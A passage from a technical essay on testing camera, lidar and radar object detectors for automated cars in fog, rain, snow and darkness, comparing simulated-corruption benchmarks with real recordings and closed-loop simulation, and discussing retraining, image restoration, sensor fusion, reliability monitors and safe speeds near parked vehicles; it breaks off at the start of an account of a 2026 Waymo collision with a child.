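In video, simulated mud should stay on the same part of the lens for the whole encounter, and simulated fog should drift gradually. ImageNet-C generates a new random fog pattern for each photograph, which is sensible for unrelated photographs. If a tester did this for each video frame, the fog would jump around ten times a second, and a pedestrian hidden in one frame might reappear in the next. Misses would then seem more independent than they are on the road, and the long runs of misses that cause crashes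 would look much rarer.

### Training on similar corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Michaelis and colleagues follow the same rule and provide four separate corruptions for developers to use in tuning their models. The purpose is to measure how a detector performs on corruptions that were not in its training data. If a developer trained on the benchmark's own snow, the network could score highly because it had learned how the simulator renders snow.

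A carmaker has good reason to break this rule, since it would be foolish to release a car that had never trained on snow. If it trains on snow, it needs a different test for snow, preferably one that uses both real recordings and a simulator that its developers didn't use. It should also keep some kinds of corruption out of training, to estimate how the detector would respond to conditions that nobody listed.

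Ordinary training data can also contain the test conditions. Most detectors were much more robust to simulated weather on nuScenes-C than on KITTI-C. Dong and colleagues think this is because nuScenes includes real bad weather, such as rain. So before comparing two detectors, a buyer should ask what weather each one's training data included.

### Why an average is not a requirement

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. However, their benchmark weights its 15 corruptions equally, as do most later benchmarks. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians under each of 14 corruptions and 60% under the 15th, darkness. Its equally weighted miss rate is under 9%. If a quarter of the pedestrians the car meets are in the dark, and the detector misses 5% of the others, it misses about 19%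 overall.

Even with correct weights, the average could not serve as a safety requirement. Each condition needs its own limit, because a low miss rate in fog does not protect someone crossing an unlit road. An average can also hide a large drop under a single corruption. CenterPoint's average mAP on nuScenes-C was 50. It lost less than 5 points under 11 of the 21 corruptions, but errors in correcting for the car's movement cut its mAP from 59 to 11.

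Using mAP creates another problem, because it depends only on how a detector ranks its detections, not on their confidence scores. Suppose a detector gives every pedestrian in clear images a confidence of 0.8 and every false detection 0.2, and fog halves these scores to 0.4 and 0.1. The pedestrians still rank above the false detections, so mAP stays at 100%. But a car that discards detections below 0.5 would detect every pedestrian in clear weather and none in fog.

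Testers should run the detector at the confidence threshold that the car will use, and count misses and false positives separately for each condition and type of object. A requirement for a car that drives at up to 50 km/h might state that, in fog with 150 metres' visibility, the detector must find at least, say, 98% of clearly visible pedestrians within 45 metres, with no more than a stated number of false positives per hour. The company would set separate limits for darkness, a dirty lens and the combinations of conditions it expects, and the detector would have to meet every limit.

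## Checking whether benchmark scores hold on the road

A detector that meets its limits in simulated fog may still miss people in real fog. It is also unclear how many of the errors it makes on recorded images would cause a crash on the road. A benchmark score is therefore useful for a requirement only if simulated weather degrades detection about as much as real weather does, and if cars using detectors with worse scores also drive worse.

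### Five detectors in real bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, then tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) describe recording these scenes in Switzerland and keeping only stretches where the bad conditions were intense.

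The table shows the average precision of YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The number of objects in each test set is in brackets.

| | Clear (BDD100K) | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 (39,711) | 0.83 (2,134) | 0.78 (7,197) | 0.84 (2,371) | 0.65 (2,000) |
| Pedestrian | 0.64 (4,242) | 0.57 (238) | 0.49 (1,826) | 0.58 (778) | 0.42 (829) |
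| Bus | 0.62 (754) | 0.69 (23) | 0.30 (200) | 0.26 (68) | 0.14 (57) |
| Truck | 0.63 (2,205) | 0.66 (401) | 0.50 (553) | 0.39 (173) | 0.06 (22) |
| Average (mAP) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

At night, mAP fell by more than half. The score fell by 35% for pedestrians and 78% for buses. Precision for pedestrians hardly changed, while recall dropped from 55% to 36%, so the detector missed nearly two thirds of the labelled pedestrians. These detectors had never trained on night images, so the result does not show how well a carmaker's detector trained on such images would do.

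How far mAP falls depends heavily on a few large vehicles, because mAP gives each class equal weight. For cars and pedestrians alone, it falls from 0.74 to 0.53, or 27%, which is half the fall across all classes. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks (23%) at night, compared with 59% of trucks in clear scenes. If the 22 are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its recall at night is 8% to 45%. The fall in truck recall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

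It is also unclear what the rain scores measure, because some of the rain images are unexplained. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, but Sakaridis and colleagues describe only 1,000 labelled ones and withhold the labels for half of them. The other three test sets have just under 500 images each, as expected.

Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the confidence scores could still be trusted. They measured the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that were correct. For YOLO11m the gap was about 0.02 in clear scenes and 0.01 at night, so its confidence scores meant much the same in both. For another detector, DETR, the gap grew from 0.44 to 0.58. This check covers only the boxes a detector outputs, so YOLO11m could do well on it and still miss most pedestrians at night.

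### Why fog seemed to cost nothing

YOLO11m's mAP was slightly higher in fog than in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues report this as a drop of zero because their formula records any gain as zero. The score for pedestrians fell by 10%, but an 11% rise in the score for buses offset this in the average. The bus score is based on only 23 buses, so finding or missing one changes recall for buses by more than 4 percentage points. Without buses, the average falls by about 2%.

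Even a 2% loss is surprisingly small, and differences between the datasets may explain it. BDD100K shows American roads and ACDC shows Swiss ones, and the cameras and traffic also differ. The foggy Swiss scenes could be easier despite the fog if their objects are larger or less crowded.

A similar effect appears even within ACDC. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained a detector on all of ACDC's conditions and measured an average precision of 53% in fog but only 32% on its clear images. The clear images contain more small objects and more objects from classes that are hard to detect. Adding real fog images to the clear training images also improved the fog score less than adding rain, snow or night images did, which also suggests that the score depends on much besides fog.

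An invented example shows how the mix of objects can reverse a result.

| | Large pedestrians | Small pedestrians | All pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 285 of 300 found (95%) | 420 of 700 found (60%) | 705 of 1,000 found (70.5%) |
| Fog | 630 of 700 found (90%) | 150 of 300 found (50%) | 780 of 1,000 found (78%) |

Fog makes both large and small pedestrians harder to detect, but the overall score rises because the foggy scenes contain more large pedestrians. If the foggy scenes had the same mix of sizes as the clear ones, the detector would find 62% of the pedestrians in them, a loss of 8.5 points.

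The labels may also make fog look easier to handle than it is. Sakaridis and colleagues told annotators to leave a region blank if they could not identify it even with the video and a clear image of the same place. Blank regions do not count in the tests. If the boxes for detection follow the same rule, a pedestrian completely hidden by fog never counts as a miss.

### Separating the weather from the scene

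ACDC contains much of the data needed for a fairer test. For every bad-weather recording, Sakaridis and colleagues drove the same route again in clear weather and matched the images by GPS position. Running each detector on both sets would remove differences between countries and roads from the comparison.

The results from Shapiro and colleagues show that this control is incomplete, because the traffic changes between the two drives. Testers should therefore also compare objects of the same class, size and visibility ratio. The camera was also behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather, so comparing fog with clear weather includes the effect of the glass.

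The best control is to photograph the same object in different conditions, such as a car that stays parked through a foggy morning and a clear afternoon, or a dummy that testers put back in the same place.

### Simulated and real weather compared

Realistic fog simulators calculate how much fog lies between the camera and each object. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use a standard formula for each pixel:

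I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the pixel's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 150 metres, a pedestrian 45 metres away keeps 41% of their contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%.

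ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, so it covers a pedestrian at the kerb as thickly as one at the end of the street. This may explain a weak result in the most direct comparison of simulated and real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on Cityscapes images with simulated corruptions and on real images from ACDC. The models perform segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

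| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, though not for every condition. The result for snow supports this conclusion, even though the simulated snow looks quite different from real snow. The low figure for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. But simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name does not reliably indicate what it tests.

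The correlation of 0.76 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a good model tends to do well in all conditions. Among the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, the correlation between clear BDD100K scores and night ACDC scores works out at 0.98, or 0.82 without DETR, which did far worse than the others. Clear daytime images therefore predicted the ranking at night fairly well, despite containing no darkness. To establish that a simulation captures the effect of weather, researchers would have to show that it predicts real scores better than clean images do.

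A high correlation also doesn't show how large the loss is. If simulated snow lowered every model's score by 5 points and real snow lowered it by 30, the correlation would be perfect, but a company that relied on the simulation would badly underestimate how many pedestrians its cars would miss.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, with a strong correlation for snow and weak ones for fog and brightness. It uses the same corruptions at the same severity and the same real dataset, so it adds little independent evidence. Neither comparison shows whether detectors, as opposed to segmentation models, rank the same in simulated and real weather.

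More realistic simulated images may not solve the problem. In 440 comparisons, people preferred Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog to that of an established method 93% of the time. Yet detectors trained on this fog and then on real foggy images at the usual learning rate did worse on real fog than detectors trained on real images alone. With a learning rate ten times higher, they did better, but by at most 0.012 mAP. The detectors had apparently learned details of the simulated fog that real fog lacks.

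*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, matches its simulated rain and snow to real photographs on a few measures of appearance. It acknowledges that this does not check whether models rank in the same order in real weather as in simulated weather. Across the models it tested, only eight of 253 pairs of corruptions had effects with a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a model's robustness to one corruption is usually a poor guide to its robustness to another.

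On this evidence, a company could use simulated snow to narrow down candidate detectors. For fog and darkness, it should test detectors on real recordings before choosing between them. To measure the miss rate, it needs real recordings of every condition, including snow.

### From detection errors to driving errors

In a recorded drive, the car's motion does not depend on what the detector being tested reports. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, BEVFusion missed a car almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds, but the hardest braking needed was only 2.4 m/s². The danger stayed low because both cars were slowing to a stop, but BEVFusion was not controlling the car in the recording. If it had been, the car might not have slowed down.

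Closed-loop simulation avoids this problem by letting the software drive. The simulator renders a scene, the software steers and brakes, and the next scene depends on those actions. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving system in CARLA, a widely used simulator. The system drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in heavy traffic with each detector, using the same tracker and planner, so any difference in driving came from the detector or from chance. They then compared several detection scores with collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which also counts route progress and traffic violations.

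| Detection score | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Change in the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |

Correlations are given as absolute values, because better detectors have fewer collisions and the correlation between the two is therefore negative. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised mAP's correlation with collisions to 0.955, which supports the case for weighting errors by danger. The same weighting lowered mAP's correlation with the driving score, because it favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

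These correlations are strong, and useful because calculating the detection scores took about four minutes, while one set of drives took three days. However, the experiment probably made the link look closer than it would be for a carmaker. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and again at the end, so some were much worse than others. A carmaker usually chooses between detectors that are all fairly good. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions, whereas benchmark scores come from different streets. And with only 16 detectors, the true correlation between mAP and collisions could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.97, so it is too early to say which score is best.

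The experiment varied the detector but not the weather, and gave the planner perfect information about lanes and traffic lights. It therefore supports using mAP to compare detectors roughly, but does not show how much more often a car would crash if fog lowered its detector's mAP by 10 points.

Schreier and colleagues also review studies of other driving software, with less encouraging results. One study concluded that recordings could not be used to safety-test software that predicts steering, although a later replication with better methods found a closer link between results on recordings and results in driving. Other work in two simulators found little or no correlation between how accurately software predicted actions or paths on recordings and how well it drove. A likely reason is that small steering errors add up and take the car to positions that the recordings do not contain.

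### The same image changes in two driver-assistance systems

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) applied 32 kinds of image change to two driver-assistance systems. The first, a segmentation model tested as a component, labelled the pixels of computer-generated street scenes. The second, an end-to-end model, kept a car in its lane and controlled its speed in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, it drove ten roads at five strengths of each image change, for a total of 50 drives per change.

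The table shows some of the results. The segmentation score is the average overlap (IoU) between the predicted and true areas of each class.

| Image change | Segmentation score | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
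| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Black patches | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise badly degraded the segmentation model but hardly affected the driving. In Udacity, snow barely changed the segmentation score but made the car fail 70% of its drives. Across the 31 changes with results for both systems, the segmentation score had almost no correlation with the share of successful drives (0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car).

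The experiment shows that an image change that is harmless for one task can be serious for another. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that the corruptions that matter most in a published benchmark also matter most for its own car. The experiment does not test whether perception errors affect driving, because the driving model does not use the segmentation model's output.

The success rates in the two simulators also had a correlation of only 0.30. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this is because Udacity simulates wheel friction, while Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion. They also trained a separate copy of the driving model for each simulator, which could account for some of the difference. A company should therefore not rely on a result from a single simulator.

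### How driving scores can mislead

A closed-loop test can also give a misleading result if it combines everything into one score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains the score used in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The score for each route is

score = percentage of route completed × p₁ × p₂ × …

with one factor p for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for driving too slowly. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without any infraction. Under one version of the rules, the penalty for slow driving applies each time, so a car that is too slow twice scores 49, slightly less than the one that hit a pedestrian. A car that sensibly slowed down in fog could therefore lose points for it. The choice of rules also changes the results: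 a driving model called Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under one version and 73.86 under the other. For a safety requirement, testers should count collisions separately and record the conditions in which they happened.

Simulated streets may also be too easy. *nuCarla* (2025) trained and tested four camera-based detection models on CARLA images, and all four scored above 0.7 mAP, substantially higher than the same models score on real nuScenes images. The paper attributes this partly to leaving out trailers and construction vehicles, which are rare and hard to detect. If a detector misses fewer objects in the simulator than on real streets, few simulated crashes could give false reassurance. Testers can reduce this problem by measuring how often and for how long the detector misses objects in real recordings, then reproducing those misses in the simulator.

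### What each kind of test can support

| Test | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated corruption | Finding weaknesses cheaply, and measuring how one controlled change affects detection of the same objects | The miss rate in real weather, or a choice between detectors for fog or darkness |
| Real recordings in bad conditions | The miss rate on real sensor data, for each condition and type of object | The effect of weather alone, unless testers match the scenes and objects, or how the car would have reacted |
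| Closed-loop simulation | Whether detection errors lead to collisions with a given tracker, planner and speed | The crash rate on real roads, because the images, traffic and vehicle motion are only approximations |
| Test track | Whether the whole car stops for the same target in repeated, controlled approaches | Performance in conditions and scenes that the track does not reproduce, or the rate of rare failures |
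| Public road | How the whole car performs in the mix of conditions it actually meets, and which conditions the list has left out | The cause of a failure without further tests, or the rate of rare failures without an enormous driving distance |

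## Choosing a remedy when recognition falls short

If a detector misses more pedestrians than its requirement allows, the developers need to know why before they choose a remedy. Suppose a car missed 30 of 1,000 pedestrians in tests at dusk in the rain. The developers can play back the recordings and sort the misses by cause.

| What the recordings show | Misses | Remedy most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
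| The pedestrian is easy to see in the camera image | 10 | Train on similar images |
| The detector found the pedestrian, but the computer was too slow | 3 | Use a smaller or faster model |
| Water drops on the lens blur the pedestrian | 7 | Clean the lens or the image |
| The image is almost black, but lidar points show a person | 6 | Combine the sensors |
| A parked van hides the pedestrian completely | 4 | Drive more slowly |

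More training would not help with the last four. Software that monitors the quality of the view is not in the table, because it doesn't find pedestrians. It can only warn the car that the detector may be missing some, and the car then has to respond, usually by slowing down.

### Training on difficult conditions

The cheapest way to get difficult training data is to corrupt the data a company already has and keep the labels. Han, Shen and colleagues did this for two lidar detectors in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They made one corrupted copy of every clean scan, with rain, snow, missing points, extra points or one of two kinds of noise, and trained the detectors on both the clean and corrupted scans. The table shows average precision for cars on KITTI's moderate grade.

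| | Clean scans | Corrupted scans |
|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, original | 80.65 | 61.03 |
| PointRCNN, retrained | 80.01 | 64.73 |
| SECOND, original | 81.61 | 62.17 |
| SECOND, retrained | 78.02 | 67.84 |

Retraining the SECOND detector gained 5.7 points on corrupted scans and lost 3.6 on clean ones. Averaged over all of the car's driving, retraining raises the score only if at least 39% of that driving is in conditions that corrupt the scans. A company with a separate limit for each condition would instead check that the retrained detector still passes in clear weather.

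The gains on corrupted scans are probably larger than a car would get on the road. The test used the same six corruptions as the training, made with the same software at the same severity, and they did not include fog.

Training also can't replace data the sensor never received. On a second dataset, ONCE, retraining raised PointRCNN's score on corrupted scans by 15 points for cars within 30 metres, but by only 0.1 for cars beyond 50 metres. SECOND gained 4 points at that longer range. A car at 110 km/h needs about 80 metres to stop on a dry road (86 with the braking formula's fixed 6 metres), so it needs to recognise cars beyond 50 metres, the range at which retraining helped PointRCNN least.

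The order of the training data may matter too. Han and colleagues ran seven existing detectors on each clean scan and its corrupted copy, and scored how much the results differed:

u = change in confidence + change in box position + 0.5 × share of boxes without a match

Training PointRCNN on the scans in order, from the smallest difference to the largest, rather than in random order raised its score for cars from 64.86 to 67.12 on corrupted scans and by 2.5 points on clean ones. This is an easy improvement if the result holds for other detectors and classes, but the comparison covers only one of each.

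Real recordings avoid the risk that the detector learns a simulator's quirks. In the experiments on signs, a network trained on photographs of real obstructions did far better than one trained on pasted shapes. But it is hard to collect enough real recordings. The clear-weather training set that Mahin and colleagues used contains 16,784 pedestrians. If fog occurs in 1% of a company's driving, the company would have to record about 100 times as much ordinary driving to collect that many pedestrians in fog. It could send cars to foggy places instead, but if all the fog comes from one valley, the detector may learn the valley's roads along with the fog. Labellers also can't label pedestrians they can't see, so they may need lidar data or staged scenes where they know everyone's position.

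### Smaller models for vehicle computers

A robust detector is of little use if the car's computer can't run it in time. Han and colleagues also built smaller versions of both detectors, with narrower networks that process less of each scan. They trained these on the same mixture of clean and corrupted data, in the improved order.

| Cars on KITTI | Score on corrupted scans | Time per clean scan | Peak memory |
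|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, original | 61.03 | 48.0 ms | 408 MB |
| PointRCNN, smaller | 64.35 | 38.5 ms | 188 MB |
| SECOND, original | 62.17 | 12.7 ms | 292 MB |
| SECOND, smaller | 67.10 | 11.8 ms | 226 MB |

The improvement comes from the training, not the smaller size, since the full-size detectors scored slightly higher when retrained on the same data (64.73 and 67.84). That comparison understates how much shrinking lowers the score, because those full-size detectors did not have the improved training order. With it, the full-size PointRCNN reached 67.12, 2.8 points more than the small one.

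The time saved on KITTI is also minor. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13 centimetres in the 9.5 milliseconds that the smaller PointRCNN saves. The saving could matter more on a slower computer that also runs the tracker and planner, but all the measurements come from a powerful desktop graphics card.

Switching to a different detector can help much more than shrinking the current one. On ONCE, shrinking PointRCNN cut its time per scan from 669 to 500 milliseconds, still more than the 400 milliseconds the braking calculation allows for all processing. SECOND took about 16 milliseconds and was also better at finding cars in corrupted scans (46.7 against 32.2).

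The results for pedestrians are less encouraging. The smaller PointRCNN scored lower than the original on corrupted ONCE scans, falling from 4.19 to 3.87 out of 100, though the original already detected very few pedestrians. The smaller SECOND's result on KITTI is more worrying. It gained 0.8 points for pedestrians in corrupted scans but lost 6.1 in clean ones, so a company that tracked only its robustness score would count the smaller model as an improvement.

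### Cleaning the input first

Wipers, water jets and heaters can remove dirt, drops and ice from a sensor. They should be tried first where they work, because they let the sensor record the scene again. Software that restores a degraded image has to run fast, and it can only estimate what the scene looked like, so it can be wrong.

*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes restoring images with a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to turn random noise into images. In training, the developers add noise to clean images step by step, and the network learns to predict that noise so it can be removed. To restore a foggy image, the network starts from noise and removes it in ten steps, using the foggy image as a guide.

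A separate step repairs the lidar data. A detector finds objects in the restored image, and the software locates the same areas in the lidar scan. Another network then adds points in those areas, with more going to objects that have few. A final module aligns and combines the two sensors' data.

The table gives average precision for cars. The rain, fog and sunlight are simulated and come from KITTI-C, while the last column uses 442 samples of real fog from the DENSE dataset, with visibility of 20 to 100 metres.

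| | Clean | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv (camera and lidar) | 85.9 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 | 4.3 |
| The same design with restoration and the new module | 85.1 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 31.9 |
| PV-RCNN (lidar only) | 84.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 13.8 |
| SECOND (lidar only) | 81.6 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 78.3 | 30.5 |

Restoration alone helped Focals Conv a great deal and accounts for most of the gain. The detector scored 59.2 in rain and 69.9 in fog before the new module was added. But both lidar-only detectors did better in simulated fog without restoration, so much of the benefit seems to come from repairing damage caused by the camera data. In real fog, the restored system was only 1.4 points ahead of SECOND, a much simpler detector.

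All the detectors scored low in real fog, even though the matching rule there was looser (an IoU of 0.5). They had been trained on KITTI, with no data from DENSE's roads or sensors. Without their scores on clear DENSE scenes, we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from fog and how much from domain shift. PV-RCNN came first in simulated fog but scored well below SECOND in real fog, which is another reason not to choose a detector by its results in simulated fog.

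The full system processes 4.3 frames a second, compared with 6.2 for Focals Conv, again on a desktop card. If the braking software waits for three detections, those frames take 0.70 seconds instead of 0.48, and a car at 50 km/h travels another 3 metres in the extra time. Restoration therefore has to make the pedestrian detectable at least 3 metres earlier to offset the delay.

The worst failures would be images that look clean but are wrong. A diffusion model fills gaps with plausible content, so it could smooth a faint pedestrian into the background or turn a patch of fog into a person. The lidar repair adds points only where the image detector has found something, so it can't help with a car the detector missed. If the detector reports an object that isn't there, the repair could add lidar points to it, and both sensors would then appear to show the object. He and colleagues tested only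 cars, so it is unknown how often these failures would happen with pedestrians.

### Combining camera, radar and lidar

Different kinds of sensors fail for different physical reasons, which is the main argument for fitting more than one kind. A camera depends on light from elsewhere, while lidar and radar emit their own signals. Fog droplets scatter lidar's laser light, but radar's much longer radio waves pass through fog with little loss.

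| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Often fails | Little affected | Little affected |
| Low sun | Often fails | Sometimes affected | Little affected |
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses distant points | Little affected |
| Reading a sign | Good | Poor | Impossible |
| Stopped car | Good in clear view | Good | Hard to tell from roadside metal |
| Person behind a van | Hidden | Hidden | Usually hidden |

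The software that processes the sensor data also matters a lot. In KITTI-C's simulated sunlight, the lidar detector 3DSSD's score fell from 80 to 26, while SECOND lost only 3 points on the same data.

People often multiply the miss rates of two sensors to estimate how often both will fail, but this works only if the failures are independent. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 4% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions, which make up 98% of encounters, and 60% in heavy snow, which makes up the other 2%. Overall, each misses 5.1%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both miss the same pedestrian in 0.26% of encounters. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the correct figure is

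0.98 × 0.04² + 0.02 × 0.60² = 0.88%

This is more than three times as high, and about four fifths of the joint misses happen in snow. The second sensor is still worth having, since it cuts the miss rate from 5.1% to 0.88%. But a company that wants to reduce it further should look at what it does in snow before adding a third sensor.

That calculation assumes that the car reacts if either sensor reports a pedestrian, which means it also reacts to false detections from both. If the car waits for both sensors to agree, it avoids most false detections but misses every pedestrian that either sensor misses, which here is 9.4%. Most modern systems avoid this choice by letting a network combine the data and learn how far to rely on each sensor. This can fail when the weather differs from the training data. In real fog, for example, Focals Conv scored 4.3 with two sensors, while SECOND scored 30.5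 with one.

Supporters of camera-only driving use results like that to argue that extra sensors cause conflicts. They add that cameras are cheap, that signs and road markings are designed for human sight, and that people drive without lidar. The cost argument is reasonable, because a cheaper system can go into more cars. The evidence on conflicts is weaker than it looks, because in these tests the camera lowered the combined system's performance. The comparison with human drivers is a poor guide for thick fog, where people also see badly.

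The strongest argument against relying on cameras alone is that the car has no other kind of sensor to check them against. If low sun hides a stopped truck from one camera, every camera facing that way may miss it too. A second kind of sensor measures distance directly and can also reveal misses that would otherwise go unlogged. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's camera-based system in glare and fog shows that the concern is practical, though it gives no failure rate to compare with cars that have lidar.

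Benchmarks also don't settle whether cameras are enough without lidar or radar. In the KITTI-C comparison, camera-only detectors scored 7 to 11 on clean data, against 78 to 84 for lidar, but they used a single camera, and the test requires an exact position in three dimensions, which favours lidar. KITTI-C has no radar data. A company can write a requirement without resolving this, by setting the distance at which the car must detect a pedestrian in fog of a given density. A camera-only car that fails would have to slow down or stay off the road in such fog.

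### Noticing that the view is poor

A car that knows when its detector is unreliable can slow down, hand over to a driver or stop. One possible signal is the detector's own confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Testers sort the boxes into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of boxes in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

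Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 85 are correct, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 50 are correct. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.075. If fog then makes the detector report no boxes for 40 more pedestrians, the ECE stays at 0.075 because it is calculated only from reported boxes.

This is why YOLO11m still looked well calibrated at night in the tests by Mahin and colleagues, despite missing most pedestrians. Other detectors' confidence scores did become less reliable. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain and 0.26 at night. At night, only 18% of the cars it reported were real, compared with 48% in clear scenes. Developers can rescale confidence scores to match the share of detections that are correct, but a correction worked out in clear weather may not hold in rain. Even good calibration only helps the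 car decide whether to brake for objects the detector has reported.

An out-of-range monitor instead checks whether the whole image resembles the training data. It typically compares the numbers inside the network with those for the training images, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit chosen by the developers. If 1% of ordinary images exceed that limit, a car processing ten images a second would average one false alarm every ten seconds. A more basic problem is that the monitor detects unfamiliar images, not missed pedestrians. It may raise an alarm at a street with odd purple lighting even though the detector finds everyone, and raise none when the detector misses someone in a grey coat against a grey wall, because the image looks ordinary.

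The monitor that Salvi and colleagues built predicts failures from the conditions. They ran the YOLOv5 detector on 6,127 street images and let an algorithm sort the images into ten groups by weather, type of road, time of day, blur, brightness and contrast. Each group has a typical example and a rule, such as "if the scene resembles this dark city street with little contrast, the detector is unreliable". The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a group partly:

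membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

Distance here means how much the image's conditions differ from the typical example, and spread means how varied the group is. An engineer can read these rules and check whether they make sense, which is an advantage over a second neural network.

However, the monitor did not work as an alarm. In the test on new images, it caught none of the roughly 11 cases (about 0.5% of the images) in which the detector dangerously missed a stopped car ahead. The same paper's safety case gives this rate as 23%, with no explanation for the difference. The monitor also raised a needless alarm in 3.2% of images, or about two minutes in an hour of similar driving.

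Salvi and colleagues stress that this drawback is small, and argue that there was little safety left to gain because they had already excluded the worst conditions. They may be right, but their monitor caught no dangerous misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have done just as well without the drawback. The rival monitors were no better. A neural network caught about 11 of 13 dangerous misses but raised needless alarms in 77% of images, and random alarms at that rate would have caught about 10.

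A likely reason is that these monitors judge the whole scene rather than individual objects. Two photographs of the same sunny street can have identical weather, brightness and contrast even if a parked car hides a child up to the chest in one of them. The test was also easier than driving in one way, because the dataset's labels supplied the weather and road type. A car would have to infer these itself and would make further errors.

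Monitors like these may still help with conditions that affect the whole view and last for minutes, such as fog or a dirty lens. The company has to test the response to the alarm as well as the alarm itself, because a warning 20 metres before a stopped car is too late at 50 km/h on a slippery road.

### Slowing down for people who are hidden

If a van hides a pedestrian completely, the car can only drive slowly enough to stop once the person appears. With no safety margin, the highest such speed is

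v = √( (μgt)² + 2μgd ) − μgt

where d is the distance ahead at which someone could step out, measured from the front of the car, and the other symbols are those of the braking formula. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, this gives:

| Someone could step out | Dry road (friction 0.7) | Slippery road (friction 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m ahead | 22 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 10 m ahead | 33 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 15 m ahead | 43 km/h | 30 km/h |
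| 20 m ahead | 51 km/h | 35 km/h |

Driving a few km/h slower can prevent a collision. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead on a dry road, a car doing 43 km/h just stops in time, but one doing 50 km/h hits the person at about 29 km/h. The faster car travels further before its brakes act, and then has more speed to lose.

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h along 200 metres of parked cars adds about 10 seconds to a trip. It is harder to decide how far ahead the car should assume someone might step out. A child can run out 2 metres ahead, but a car that allowed for this everywhere would have to pass every parked vehicle at 11 km/h. The company therefore has to decide where people are likely to step out, such as near a school at drop-off time.

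### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was daylight, and the road was dry. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front of it.

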